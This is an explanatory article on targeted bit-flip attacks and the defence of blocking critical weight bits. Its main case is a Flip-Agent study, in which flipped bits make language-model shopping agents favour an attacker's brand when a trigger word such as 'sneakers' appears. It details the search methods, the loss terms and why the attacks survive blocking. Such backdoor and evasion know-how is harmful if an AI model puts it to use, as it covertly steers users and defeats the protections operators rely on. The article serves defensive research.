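# Blocking the most critical weight bits as a defence against targeted bit-flip attacks

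## What is a targeted bit-flip attack, and what does it mean to block a bit?

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer stores them in memory as bits, each a one or a zero. A bit-flip attack changes the network's behaviour by switching a few of these bits to the opposite value while the network is in use. The attacker does not change the training data or the inputs. In a targeted attack, the altered network gives the attacker's chosen output for certain inputs and otherwise works much as before.

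Targeted bit-flip attacks need very few flips, often a few dozen or fewer, and attackers choose them with a search algorithm. One proposed defence is for the defender to run the search first, list the highest-ranked bits, and make those bits impossible to flip. Researchers call this blocking, securing or protecting the critical bits.

### How memory holds a weight

Many deployed networks store each weight as an 8-bit integer, which saves memory and energy. All the weights in a layer share a step size Δ, and the integer counts steps. Computers normally write signed integers in a code called two's complement, in which the eight bits b₇ to b₀ stand for

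w = Δ × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀)

as Rakin, He and Fan explain in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), the paper that introduced the standard search for vulnerable bits in such networks. They set Δ so that the largest weight in the layer comes to 127 steps.

For example, if a layer's largest weight is 1.27, then Δ is 0.01 and a weight of 0.05 is stored as the integer 5, or 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, which is 0.04. Flipping b₆ gives 01000101, which is 69 steps, or 0.69. Flipping b₇, known as the sign bit, subtracts 128 steps and gives 10000101, which is −123 steps, or −1.23, rather than −0.05. This change of 1.28 is the largest that a single flip can make to an 8-bit weight in this layer, and it is barely more than the layer's largest weight.

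Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling. The common 32-bit format has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 mantissa bits that encode a whole number m:

w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e−127) × (1 + m/2²³)

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) use the weight 0.15625 as their example in *Terminal Brain Damage*. It equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so the stored exponent e is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111100, which is 252, and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, roughly 5 followed by 37 zeros. Flipping a bit midway down the mantissa changes only the sixth decimal place of the original weight. Flipping the sign bit changes only the sign, giving −0.15625.

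The direction of a flip also matters. Any weight with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and most trained weights have magnitudes below 1. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can therefore only make a small number smaller. Hong and colleagues found that, in the networks where they checked direction, every exponent flip that did serious damage went from 0 to 1.

An attacker might alter stored bits through highly privileged malware or compromised firmware, but most of this research assumes an attack called Rowhammer. Main memory stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and these capacitors are arranged in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can make capacitors in neighbouring rows leak enough charge to change their bits, even though the attacker's program has no permission to write to that data. Much of the work on choosing and blocking bits changes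 them in software instead of using Rowhammer, which assumes that the attacker can reach any bit in the model.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack aims only to reduce the network's accuracy towards the level of guessing, and anyone who uses the network will soon notice the drop.

Targeted attacks are harder to notice because the altered network still gives normal results on ordinary inputs. In *Aegis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds. A backdoor attack makes the network misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, while a sample-wise attack makes it misclassify only one particular input. They cite a sample-wise attack that needed fewer than eight flips on average against ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers. Targeted attacks can also be used against language models that carry out tasks with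 tools. In an example from *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the word "sneakers" in a customer's request makes a shopping agent recommend Adidas.

Targeted and untargeted attacks are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) calls three attacks on image classifiers "targeted". The first sends every image to one class of the attacker's choosing, which destroys the classifier as thoroughly as an untargeted attack would. The second moves one class of images to another and ignores what happens to the rest. Only the third, called stealthy, also tries to keep the other classes right. Flipping 27 of its 88 million bits made ResNet-18 label every hen in the ImageNet photograph collection a goose, while it still scored 59.35 per cent on the validation images. An undamaged 8-bit ResNet-18 scores about 69.5 per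 cent on them, according to earlier measurements by Rakin, He and Fan, so even the stealthy attack left other behaviour only partly intact.

The word "targeted" is also ambiguous. Some papers use it to mean only that the attacker selects the bits instead of flipping them at random. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) has "Targeted Chain of Bit Flips" in its full title, but its discussion describes the attack as mainly untargeted, and its main results measure how far accuracy falls. In a side experiment with a chosen output, a search using images from a single class found 18 flips that sent 99.63 per cent of all test images to that class, so this attack too ruined accuracy on the other classes. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) likewise refers to targeted sign flips and measures lost accuracy. Both papers discuss protecting critical bits,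 but their evidence on that protection concerns accuracy loss and applies to attacks with a chosen output only by analogy.

### How an attacker finds the bits

Nearly all of this work assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's architecture and weights. Even this attacker cannot try every combination of bits, because an 8-bit ResNet-18 has 93 million bits and no computer could test every way to choose even ten. The progressive bit search that Rakin and colleagues published in 2019 instead chooses bits greedily, one at a time, and many later attacks are variations on it.

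The attacker first expresses the goal as a loss, a single number that measures how close the network is to behaving as desired. In an untargeted attack, the loss is the network's ordinary error on a small batch of images, and the attacker tries to increase it. The attacker in the 2019 paper used 256 images for ImageNet, with the undamaged network's own answers in place of correct labels. The flip budget is the largest number of bits the attacker may change.

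Each round of the search then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every bit, that is, how steeply the loss would change if the bit's value moved slightly.
2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient, flip it, record the loss that results, and put the bit back.
3. Compare the layers, and make permanent the one flip that raised the loss most.
4. Start again on the altered network, and stop when the accuracy has collapsed or the budget has run out.

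The second step includes trial flips because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a flip can be a large one. The attack therefore uses the gradient ranking only to pick candidates, then chooses between them by the measured loss.

Turning this into a targeted attack takes little more than a different loss. For the stealthy hen-to-goose attack, the authors of *T-BFA* added two errors together:

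loss = error on hens, with "goose" counted as the right answer + error on all other images, with their true labels

and searched for flips that lower the sum. The first term pulls hens towards the wrong label, while the second penalises any flip that disturbs the rest. Wang and colleagues build their 2026 agent attack on the same pattern, with one term for inputs that contain the trigger and a penalty for changed outputs on inputs that do not, along with some additions specific to language models. Their search ranks whole weights instead of single bits. It shortlists the 50 weights with the largest gradients within a high-influence group, tries every bit in each of them, keeps the flip that lowers the loss most, and repeats until it has spent a budget of 50 flips.

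The sixth bit on a greedy search's list is the best one the search could find after the first five had flipped. It might have chosen a different bit on an undamaged network or after five different flips. A different loss, batch of images or ranking rule could also produce a different list. The simplest version of Galil and colleagues' attack, for instance, uses no gradients or data. It takes the weights with the largest absolute values in the first ten layers and flips their sign bits, with at most one flip per filter in image networks. A bit is therefore critical according to a particular search and for a particular goal, so the model has no single list of critical bits for a defender to find.

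### Measuring the damage

Attack success rate (ASR), the usual measure for targeted attacks with a trigger, is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the trigger word appears in 200 requests and the agent recommends the attacker's brand in 190 of them, the ASR is 95 per cent.

A high ASR is of little use to an attacker who wants to stay hidden if the model fails on other inputs, so papers also report clean data accuracy (CDA). For an image classifier, this normally means accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Wang and colleagues define it differently for their agents, as the share of trigger-free inputs on which the altered agent gives the same final output as the original. An altered agent that reproduces all the original's outputs, including its mistakes, therefore scores 100 per cent, which is appropriate because the measure is meant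 to show whether anyone would notice a change.

Untargeted attacks call for accuracy reduction, or AR, the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

AR = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Rakin, He and Fan reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is an AR of 99.9 per cent. Comparing AR across datasets needs some care, because the accuracy of random guessing depends on the number of classes. Guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with only ten classes. A CIFAR-10 network that falls from 92 per cent to the level of guessing therefore has an AR of only 89 per cent. Galil and colleagues also use a mean version, which averages the AR over attacks of one flip, two flips and so on up to some limit, so an attack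 that does its damage in the first few flips scores higher.

A defence could have a low AR but a high ASR if it preserved the network's accuracy while a trigger still worked on nearly every input that contained it.

### What blocking means in an experiment and in a machine

In a simulation, blocking a bit means forbidding the attack's search to use it. The experimenters run the attack once, note the bits it chose, block them, and run it again. Yao and colleagues did this in rounds, each time blocking the bits chosen in the previous round. Wang and colleagues blocked up to 100 of the bits their own attack reported. These tests don't change any hardware, and blocking adds no overhead. A blocked bit never flips, so an attack that still succeeds must have used other bits.

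A working system would need a physical or software way to get the same effect, and researchers have proposed several. Galil and colleagues suggest keeping spare copies of the important bits and taking a majority vote whenever the network runs, so that an attacker has to corrupt most copies of the same bit at once. They propose copying only the critical sign bits because copying all of them would multiply the memory and bandwidth those bits need.

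They also suggest error-correcting codes, which store a few check bits alongside the data to find and repair errors. Standard server memory adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can repair one flipped bit per group and detect two, but three or more may escape detection. This protection makes it harder to flip a bit with any effect, which is a weaker guarantee than the one simulated.

Another approach is to protect the weights by changing where they are stored. Yao and colleagues propose loading the most vulnerable layers into the processor's cache and locking them there, so that corruption of the copy in main memory does not affect the computation. Some processors already let an administrator reserve parts of the cache for one application. A system might also move critical weights to memory rows that are not next to rows an attacker's program can access. Researchers have proposed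 a similar separation to protect the core of an operating system from ordinary programs.

These mechanisms mostly work on units larger than a bit. An error-correcting code covers a group of bits, a cache holds whole blocks of memory, and moving a row moves thousands of weights together. A real system that set out to protect 100 scattered bits would therefore also protect many of their neighbours, with more overhead than protecting 100 bits alone would require. The simulated tests include neither the extra protection nor the overhead.

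### Why the idea looks promising

Blocking is attractive because a few chosen bit flips can ruin a network while many random flips often do little harm, which suggests that protecting only the critical bits should be effective and require few resources. In the experiments of Rakin and colleagues, flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18 to guessing, while 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet models and report that for many of them even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently lower accuracy, whereas two chosen sign flips removed 99.8 per cent of ResNet-50's accuracy. Two chosen flips also reduced the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on a set of mathematics problems from 78 per cent to zero, while the model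 still scored 70 per cent after 27 random flips.

Fewer bits serve the attacker's purpose in a targeted attack, so the defence might seem to suit these attacks even better. Hong and colleagues examined a small floating-point network that classifies handwritten digits. About half of its 21,840 weights contained a bit that, if flipped alone, would cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Only 141 could make the network classify a chosen 4 as a 6 while keeping overall accuracy within 5 per cent of the original, and 4 and 6 were one of the more exposed pairs of digits.

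The contrast between random and chosen flips holds for 8-bit integer weights and for sign bits, but not for the exponents of floating-point weights. In Rakin, He and Fan's test, a single random flip of a top exponent bit broke ResNet-18, and in the test by Galil and colleagues, one random exponent flip left Qwen3-30B-A3B with 6 per cent accuracy. Hong and colleagues estimated that between 41 and 49 per cent of weights in large ImageNet networks were vulnerable at the top exponent bit, which is too many for a short list of protected weights to cover. A defender of a floating-point network would do better to guard the top exponent bit of every weight, which is one bit in 32, before trying to identify the weights that matter most.

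Even for integers, the evidence from random flips shows only that harmful bits make up a small share of the total, and a small share of 93 million can still be a large number. Yao and colleagues mention that a single flip in an 8-bit network caused no observable loss of accuracy 99 per cent of the time. If the same held for ResNet-18, about 930,000 of its bits would cause an observable loss. Most of them presumably do only slight damage on their own, and nobody has shown that an attacker could build a successful attack from just any of them. But the attacker in the 2019 experiment needed 13 flips, and a defender cannot infer from that result how many other sets of 13 would have worked as well.

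## What happened when an attack's own best bits were blocked?

In March 2026, Wang and colleagues ran their attack on six language models working as shopping agents, then blocked flips in up to 100 of the bits the attack had identified as most critical. This made little difference. In every model, the attack still succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the inputs that contained its trigger, and the average success rate across the six models fell from 96.6 per cent to 93.2 per cent.

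The paper appeared at the Design Automation Conference and is mainly about the attack, called Flip-Agent. It describes the blocking test in one paragraph and one small table near the end, so some details that matter for judging the test are missing.

### The attack on a shopping agent

Wang and colleagues took their tasks from a simulated online shop that Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe in *WebShop*. It has 1.18 million products copied from amazon.com and 12,087 instructions that hired workers wrote for an imaginary shopping assistant. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent has to type a search, open some results, read product pages, choose options such as size and colour, and click "Buy".

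The attacker wants the agent to pick a particular vendor whenever the request contains a trigger word. For each run, the experimenters drew a vendor at random, such as Adidas or Nike, and chose a trigger that shoppers already use, such as "sneakers" or "shirts", so the attacker doesn't have to alter the request. For example, the agent would pick Adidas for a customer who asks for sneakers, but would still pick the same lamp as before the attack for one who asks for a lamp.

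A customer might never notice the attack. WebShop scores a purchase on product type, requested attributes and options, and price, so an agent under attack could buy waterproof Adidas sneakers with soft soles for 80 dollars and still get a full score on the instruction above.

The loss that the search tries to lower has terms for four things:

- **The chosen output.** On requests with the trigger, the loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to choose the attacker's vendor.
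- **Unchanged clean behaviour.** On requests without the trigger, the loss rises if the agent's output moves away from the original agent's output.
- **Attention to the trigger.** A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight each earlier word gets when it produces the next one. One word in a long request may get very little, so this term favours flips that make the model attend more to the trigger.
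- **Output format.** An agent acts by writing commands in a fixed form. In WebShop these look like search[red shoes] or choose[Size 9], and the shop cannot carry out a garbled command. This term favours flips that leave the format intact, since an agent that can no longer shop is no use to the attacker.

The search divides the model's weights into a high-influence group and a low-influence group, and normally looks for flips in the high-influence group. Each round tries flipping all eight bits of the 50 weights with the largest gradients in that group, a total of 400 trial flips. If none lowers the loss, the search finds a useful flip in the low-influence group by the same method, then returns to the high-influence group for the next round.

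This search contributes far more to the attack than the attention term does. Replacing it with a plain ranking of all weights by gradient reduced the mean success rate from 96.6 per cent to 19.6 per cent. Removing only the attention term gave a mean of 78.5 per cent.

The 78.5 figure may be unreliable, however. The six success rates behind it are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a different attack, Flip-S, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*. Two different attacks are very unlikely to have identical rates on six models, so one of the columns may have been copied by mistake. The blocking results are in a separate table and do not repeat these numbers.

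Without any defence, Flip-Agent reached an attack success rate (ASR) of between 92.6 and 99.2 per cent, depending on the model. On inputs without the trigger, the altered agents gave the same final output as the originals 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Of three older attacks adapted to the shopping task, the best on each model reached an ASR of between 61 and 89 per cent. The older attacks were at some disadvantage, because they were designed for image classifiers and for an attacker who creates the trigger as well as choosing the bits. Flip-Agent was still the strongest attack in the comparison, so it is a demanding test for a defence.

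### The defender's advantage

Wang and colleagues tried blocking because they found no existing defence that suited agents. Most earlier defences dealt with image classifiers or untargeted attacks. *Aegis* addresses targeted attacks, but it changes the structure of an image classifier in a way that does not carry over to language models.

The test was run in simulation on six open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion weights, all stored at 8 bits. The attack used 25 prompts with the trigger and 25 without to guide its search, and none of these were used for testing. It could flip at most 50 bits. Results were averaged over five runs of each experiment.

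A budget of 50 is common in this research. Flip-S also used it, on image models, and Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used it in *TFL*, an attack that makes a language model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question, for instance that William Henry Harrison was the first US president. Guo and colleagues also note that models with integer weights usually take more flips to subvert than models with floating-point weights, so the 8-bit setting probably favours the defender slightly.

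The defender in this test is assumed to have full knowledge of the attack, which no real defender could count on. The defender can therefore identify exactly the bits that Flip-Agent reports as most critical, and blocks 50, 75 or 100 of them. The block never fails. The table gives the ASR in per cent for each model. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | No defence | 50 bits blocked | 75 bits blocked | 100 bits blocked | Fall with 100 blocked (points) |
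|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 3.5 |
| AgentLM-7B | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 95.2 | 4.0 |
| AgentLM-13B | 94.4 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 95.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 96.6 | 95.6 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 3.4 |

The attack's success rate fell by a mean of about 1.0 percentage point with 50 bits blocked, 1.9 with 75 and 3.4 with 100. Blocking 100 bits doubled the attack's failure rate, but only from 3.4 per cent to 6.8. Out of 1,000 customers who ask for sneakers, the attacker would steer 966 without the defence and 932 with it.

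The authors conclude that blocking critical bits gives only limited protection and is not enough on its own to stop the attack. The table supports this in all six models for the sets they blocked. It does not support the conclusion for blocking in general, because the largest set was 100 bits.

### What the attack must have done

Wang and colleagues do not describe what happened between blocking the bits and measuring the ASR, but an ASR above 90 per cent implies that the attack searched again and found good replacements. Its budget was 50 flips, so blocking the 50 bits it had identified ruled out its whole original plan. If it had only tried those bits and failed, the agent would have been unchanged, and nothing would have made it favour the attacker's vendor. An older attack's results suggest that an agent rarely picks that vendor without effective flips, because after that attack spent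 its own 50 flips on AgentLM-13B, the agent chose the vendor on none of the requests with the trigger.

The authors do not say how they ran this renewed search, and the details affect how strong the result is. They do not say whether the attacker still had only 50 flips after the blocking. If the budget grew, the attack may have made up for less damaging bits by flipping more of them. They also do not explain how an attack that makes 50 flips produced a list of 100 critical bits. The extra 50 could have come from a longer run, since the authors ran the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with budgets of up to 100. They could also have come from repeated rounds of attacking and blocking, as in the *DeepHammer* experiments, or from the next-best candidates in each round of the search.

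These three methods would produce different lists. In a single long run, the search picks the sixtieth bit to work alongside the 59 flips before it, so that bit may be of little use to an attacker who cannot make those flips. Repeated rounds would list the bits the attack picks first, then the bits it picks once those are blocked, and these seem more worth blocking. Failure with this list would be stronger evidence against the defence.

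The published figures also don't include the number of flips the attack needed after blocking. On undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Flip-Agent came close to its highest success rate after about 40 flips, which left around ten of its budget of 50 unused. If blocking had forced it to use 48, the ASR at 50 flips would hardly have changed, but an attacker would have had to cause about eight more flips in real memory. Without the flip count, it is unclear whether blocking made the attack harder to carry out.

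### Are the falls real?

Some of the falls are tiny, such as the 0.2-point drop in ASR on Llama-3.2-3B with 50 bits blocked. The paper reports that results varied by less than 5 per cent between repeated runs, but doesn't specify the measure of variation. If it means a standard deviation of five points, the least favourable reading, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about three points, and most of the individual falls in the table would be indistinguishable from noise. Averaging over six models reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, so the mean fall of 1.0 points with 50 bits blocked could still be chance, but the mean fall of 3.4 points with 100 blocked probably isn't.

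The tests may also have used few prompts. In the paper's main comparison of attacks, 22 of the 24 figures for behaviour without the trigger are multiples of five, as would be expected if each test used about 20 prompts. WebShop has thousands of instructions, so a larger test was possible.

Still, the results are too consistent to be noise alone. In all six models, the ASR fell each time the defender blocked more bits. If blocking had no effect and the errors were independent, a given model's four figures would be in descending order only one time in 24. Blocking these bits almost certainly hindered the attack a little, but the size of the effect on any one model is uncertain.

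The effect per bit did not shrink as the defender blocked more bits, which is slightly surprising because the list supposedly starts with the most valuable ones. Blocking the first 50 bits reduced the attack's effect by 1.0 point on average, the next 25 by a further 0.9, and the last 25 by a further 1.5. Three noisy measurements are too few to extrapolate from safely, and tests with much larger protected sets are a better guide to the effect of blocking more bits. But these figures give no sign that the defence had reached its limit at 100 bits.

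The six models are also less varied than their names suggest, because five are versions of Meta's Llama, including both AgentLM models and the one from DeepSeek. The sixth, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, showed the largest fall, at 4.9 points. One model is weak evidence that other families respond more strongly, but the possibility is worth testing.

### How far the failure generalises

The attack still succeeded even though the defender had the attack's own list of best bits. A defender who has to guess at that list, and who blocks equally few bits, should expect to do no better. Had the attack failed, real defenders would have learned less from this idealised test because, as the authors point out, they rarely know which algorithm or settings an attacker will use.

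This argument applies to defenders who try to predict the attacker's first choice of bits, and it does not show that every set of 100 bits would fail. The defender in the test knew which bits the attack would choose on an unprotected model, but apparently not which it would choose next. Even a defender who fully knows the attack may not know the best bits to block. Suppose an attacker has ten good sets of 50 bits, each of which works only if it is complete, and the first choice shares no bits with the other nine, which all have a few bits in common. Blocking the whole first set would leave the other nine usable, while blocking just one of its bits and one of the shared bits would spoil all ten. The experiment does not address whether real models have such shared bits, and the question remains open.

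The other limit is the size of the protected set. A model with 8 billion weights at 8 bits each has 64 billion weight bits, so protecting 100 of them covers about 1.6 per billion. Across the six models, the protected share ranges from about one per billion for AgentLM-13B to about four per billion for Llama-3.2-3B. The falls do not follow this share closely. AgentLM-13B had the smallest share but lost 3.6 points, more than either of the models with 8 billion weights.

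Protecting many more than 100 bits would take little storage. Two spare copies of a million bits would fill a quarter of a megabyte, plus a somewhat longer list of where each bit belongs, while the model takes up eight gigabytes. Checking the copies while the model runs would add work, and real protection mechanisms often cover whole blocks of memory. Even so, a defender who could protect 100 scattered bits could probably protect many more.

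### What the test left out

Wang and colleagues tested the defence only against their prompt-level attack, in which the trigger appears in the customer's own request. They also describe an internal-trigger attack, in which the trigger appears in material the agent handles partway through the task. This attack is harder because the trigger sits in a much longer text, which on Llama-3.1-8B can be more than seven times as long as the request. Without any defence, the internal-trigger attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, and only 22 per cent on the DeepSeek model.

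In a third version, the attacker chooses a tool and makes the agent call it. This succeeded 89 per cent of the time on average, in tests on a separate collection of tool-using tasks with a partly different set of models.

The defence was therefore tested against the most successful version of the attack. An attack that works only half the time may have fewer good alternative sets of bits, so blocking 100 of its best bits could lower its success rate more. This is a guess, but it would be simple to check by blocking the same numbers of bits against the internal-trigger attack.

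The blocking table also gives no figures for behaviour without the trigger, which is a serious omission because a targeted attack has to stay hidden. The renewed search may have kept its success rate up by choosing flips that disturbed other requests more, since the loss penalises such flips but does not forbid them. In that case, the defence would have made the attack easier to notice. An attack can have a high ASR and still disrupt most other requests. On undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Flip-S steered 81.5 per cent of the requests that contained the trigger, but the agent's output matched the original on only 20 per cent of the others. The agent's owner would probably soon see that something was wrong.

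The paper also reports no comparison with blocking randomly chosen bits. Out of 64 billion bits, 100 random ones would almost never include a bit that the attack would flip, so the comparison would have amounted to repeating the undefended attack. It would still have shown how much the ASR varies between repetitions when blocking does nothing, and so which of the small falls to take seriously.

There is a little evidence that the result extends beyond Flip-Agent. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, which proposes a different kind of defence, state that existing protection of critical bits was also insufficient against Flip-S. They cite the Flip-S paper for this but give no figures, so this is weaker evidence than a second table of results would be. Unlike Flip-Agent, Flip-S flips bits in the scale factors, the step sizes that turn stored integers into weights, and a single flip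 there alters a whole group of weights. A defender who listed only the critical bits of the weights would leave the scale factors unprotected.

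## Why does an attack survive the loss of its best bits?

A search for critical bits finds one set of flips that works, but a large network usually has many others. If a defender blocks the first set, the attacker can search again and use different bits. The defence succeeds only if the remaining bits are so much weaker that the attacker cannot reach the goal within the flip budget.

### How the search replaces a blocked bit

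The search in *DeepHammer* (Yao et al., 2020) can handle a blocked bit without modification. In each round, it ranks trial flips by the accuracy lost and picks the highest-ranked bit that the target computer's memory can flip. If the top bit is blocked, the search moves to the second, and the attacker loses only the difference in damage between the two in that round.

The replacement also affects every later round, because the search recalculates the gradients after each flip. Suppose it originally chose bits A, B and C, and the defender blocks A. The search might now start with D, and then choose E and F because they do more damage alongside D than B and C would. A defender who has only the original list has no reason to protect D, E or F.

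Blocking a longer list of bits from the same search run may not help much. Liu and Chen ran the progressive bit search on eight undefended language models and tracked perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity passed 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, after 2 to 18 flips. A search that continues to 100 flips therefore selects most of its bits using the gradients of a model that no longer works, and those gradients are probably a poor guide to which bits would break a working model.

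### The exact condition for a complete defence

Call a set of flips successful if it achieves the attacker's goal without exceeding the flip budget. A protected set of bits stops every attack within that budget if, and only if:

*the protected set contains at least one bit from every successful set.*

If some successful set contains no protected bit, the attacker can flip exactly that set. If every successful set contains a protected bit, the attacker cannot complete any of them. The defender doesn't need to block a whole set, since one missing bit is enough to spoil it. (If the remaining bits still work without the missing one, they form a smaller successful set, which must contain a protected bit of its own.)

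A defence is complete only if every successful set of bit flips includes at least one protected bit. A large network has far too many combinations of bits for a defender to check this directly. Finding one successful set that avoids the protected bits shows that the defence is incomplete. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the defence is complete, because a greedy search can miss combinations that a better search would find.

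If an attacker has 20 sets of bit flips that each break the model, and no two sets share a bit, the defender must protect at least 20 bits, because protecting one bit can block at most one set. This requirement is strictest when a single flip is enough. If 50 different bits can each break the model alone, the defender must protect all 50.

Repeated rounds of attacking and blocking can also give an upper limit. Suppose a perfect search finds a set of bits that makes the attack succeed, the defender blocks the whole set, and they repeat this until the search fails. If the search succeeds in m rounds with a budget of k flips per round, the smallest complete defence has between m and m × k bits. Real searches can miss successful sets, so in practice only the lower limit is reliable.

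### An example with flat and steep rankings

Suppose an attacker can flip five bits and needs a total effect of 9.5, in a model where the effects of separate flips add up.

In a flat ranking, the best bit has an effect of 3.00, the next 2.98, then 2.96, and so on down in steps of 0.02. The best five add up to 14.8. Blocking the best n bits moves the attacker n places down the list, which costs 0.02n on each of the five flips:

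best remaining total = 14.8 − 0.1n

With 50 bits blocked, the attacker still reaches a total of 9.8 and succeeds. With 53 blocked, the total is exactly 9.5 and the attack still succeeds. It first fails when 54 are blocked. An experimenter who stopped at 50 would see the attack succeed every time and might wrongly conclude that blocking never works.

Before the defence stops the attack, it increases the number of flips the attacker needs, which a success rate would not show. Without the defence, the attacker needs only four flips, which add up to 11.88. Once the defender has blocked 30 bits, the best four add up to 9.48 and the attacker needs a fifth. The attacker's budget also makes a large difference, because an attacker who could flip six bits would keep succeeding until the defender had blocked 69.

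If the defender instead blocks each successful set of five bits as the attacker finds it, the attack works for eleven rounds and fails in the twelfth, with 55 bits blocked. From these rounds alone, the defender could conclude only that the smallest complete defence blocks between 11 and 55 bits. The actual number is 54, but it could have been close to 11 if many successful sets had shared a few bits.

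In a steep ranking, the effects are 9, 0.9, 0.09 and so on, each a tenth of the one before. The first two bits total 9.9, which is enough for the attack. Blocking the first bit stops the attack, because all the other bits add up to no more than 1. Blocking only the second bit would also work, because the remaining bits add up to at most 9.1.

### Why real effects do not simply add up

In real networks, bit flips interact. Yao and colleagues found that flipping extra bits reduced the damage, so their attack had to flip exactly the bits they had chosen.

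Galil and colleagues explain one way this happens in image networks. A filter multiplies each pixel in a small patch by a weight and adds up the results. Flipping the signs of two weights, w₁ and w₂, changes the output by

−2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels they multiply. An edge-detecting filter often has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. If the weights are 1 and −1 and both pixels are 5, the first flip changes the output by −10 and the second changes it by +10, which cancels the damage completely. This is why their attack flips at most one sign per filter.

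Flips can also succeed together when none would alone. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested an 8-bit version of the language model Qwen3-4B on judging whether film reviews were positive. When they allowed flips only in its integer weights, they found no single flip that pushed accuracy below chance, but three together reduced it from 97 per cent to zero. A defender who looked only for individually dangerous bits would have found none to block.

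The covering condition still holds when flips interact, because it applies to whole sets of flips. Blocking the highest-ranked bits is always the best use of a given number of blocks in the additive example, but in a real network, where flips interact, it could be better to block a lower-ranked bit that many successful sets depend on.

### The ten-round test of 2020

The earliest direct evidence comes from *DeepHammer*, an untargeted attack. Yao and colleagues attacked VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images. They ran ten rounds, each time blocking the bits from earlier rounds and letting the search use any other bit, whether or not real memory could flip it. The attack did not become noticeably weaker as the blocked bits accumulated. The researchers concluded that the network had too many vulnerable bits for protecting a few of them to be practical.

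They show the result only as curves of accuracy against flips, and don't state how many bits they had blocked by the end. Their shortest published attack on this network used 13 flips. If each round blocked about that many, they had blocked roughly 120 bits before the tenth round, or about one in nine million.

Ten successful rounds with no repeated bits mean that a complete defence must block at least ten bits. They do not show that it would need to block thousands, because the search never failed and so set no upper limit. In the flat example, the attacker would also have succeeded in all ten rounds, and the defence would have begun to work two rounds later. The test is good evidence against blocking small numbers of the bits an attack chooses, but weaker evidence about larger or better-chosen sets.

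The paper also lists three complete sets of flips, or "chains", that the search found for VGG-16 under the limits of a real memory chip.

| Flips in the chain | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 93.24% | 10.82% |
| 18 | 93.24% | 10.70% |
| 20 | 93.24% | 10.88% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent, so all three chains of bit flips make the classifier useless. The chains have no bits in common, so blocking every bit in one would leave the other two intact.

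The three chains overlap much more in their locations than in their exact bits. The paper lists each bit's memory page, a block of 4,096 weights, and all three chains use pages 1, 9 and 3720. The 51 flips fall on only 39 of the network's roughly 34,000 pages, even though the search never took two bits from the same page within a chain. Protecting page 1 would have broken all three chains, though a new search might well have avoided that page. Still, the overlap suggests that vulnerable bits cluster in certain parts of a network, and that a defender might do better to protect regions than individual bits.

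### How many single bits can break a language model?

Newer work on language models measures redundancy more directly, by counting the bits that can each by itself break a model. These attacks are also untargeted.

Guo and colleagues ranked weights by multiplying each weight's gradient by the largest change that one flip could make without taking the weight outside its layer's normal range. They tried the 100 highest-ranked flips one at a time. They counted a flip as critical if it reduced accuracy below the score expected from guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

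In BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, a search found between 8 and 53 critical bits on MMLU in each of seven models, including 52 in Llama-3.1-8B. With the models stored at 8 bits and flips allowed only in the integer weights, the count fell to 2 in six of the models and to none in the seventh, Gemma3-12B. These are minimum counts, since the search tested only 100 candidates.

Even in a model stored at 8 bits, however, some small components, such as the weights that rescale signals between layers, usually stay in floating point. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips there as well, the count for Gemma3-12B rose from none to 22, all of which a defender who protected only the integer weights would have missed.

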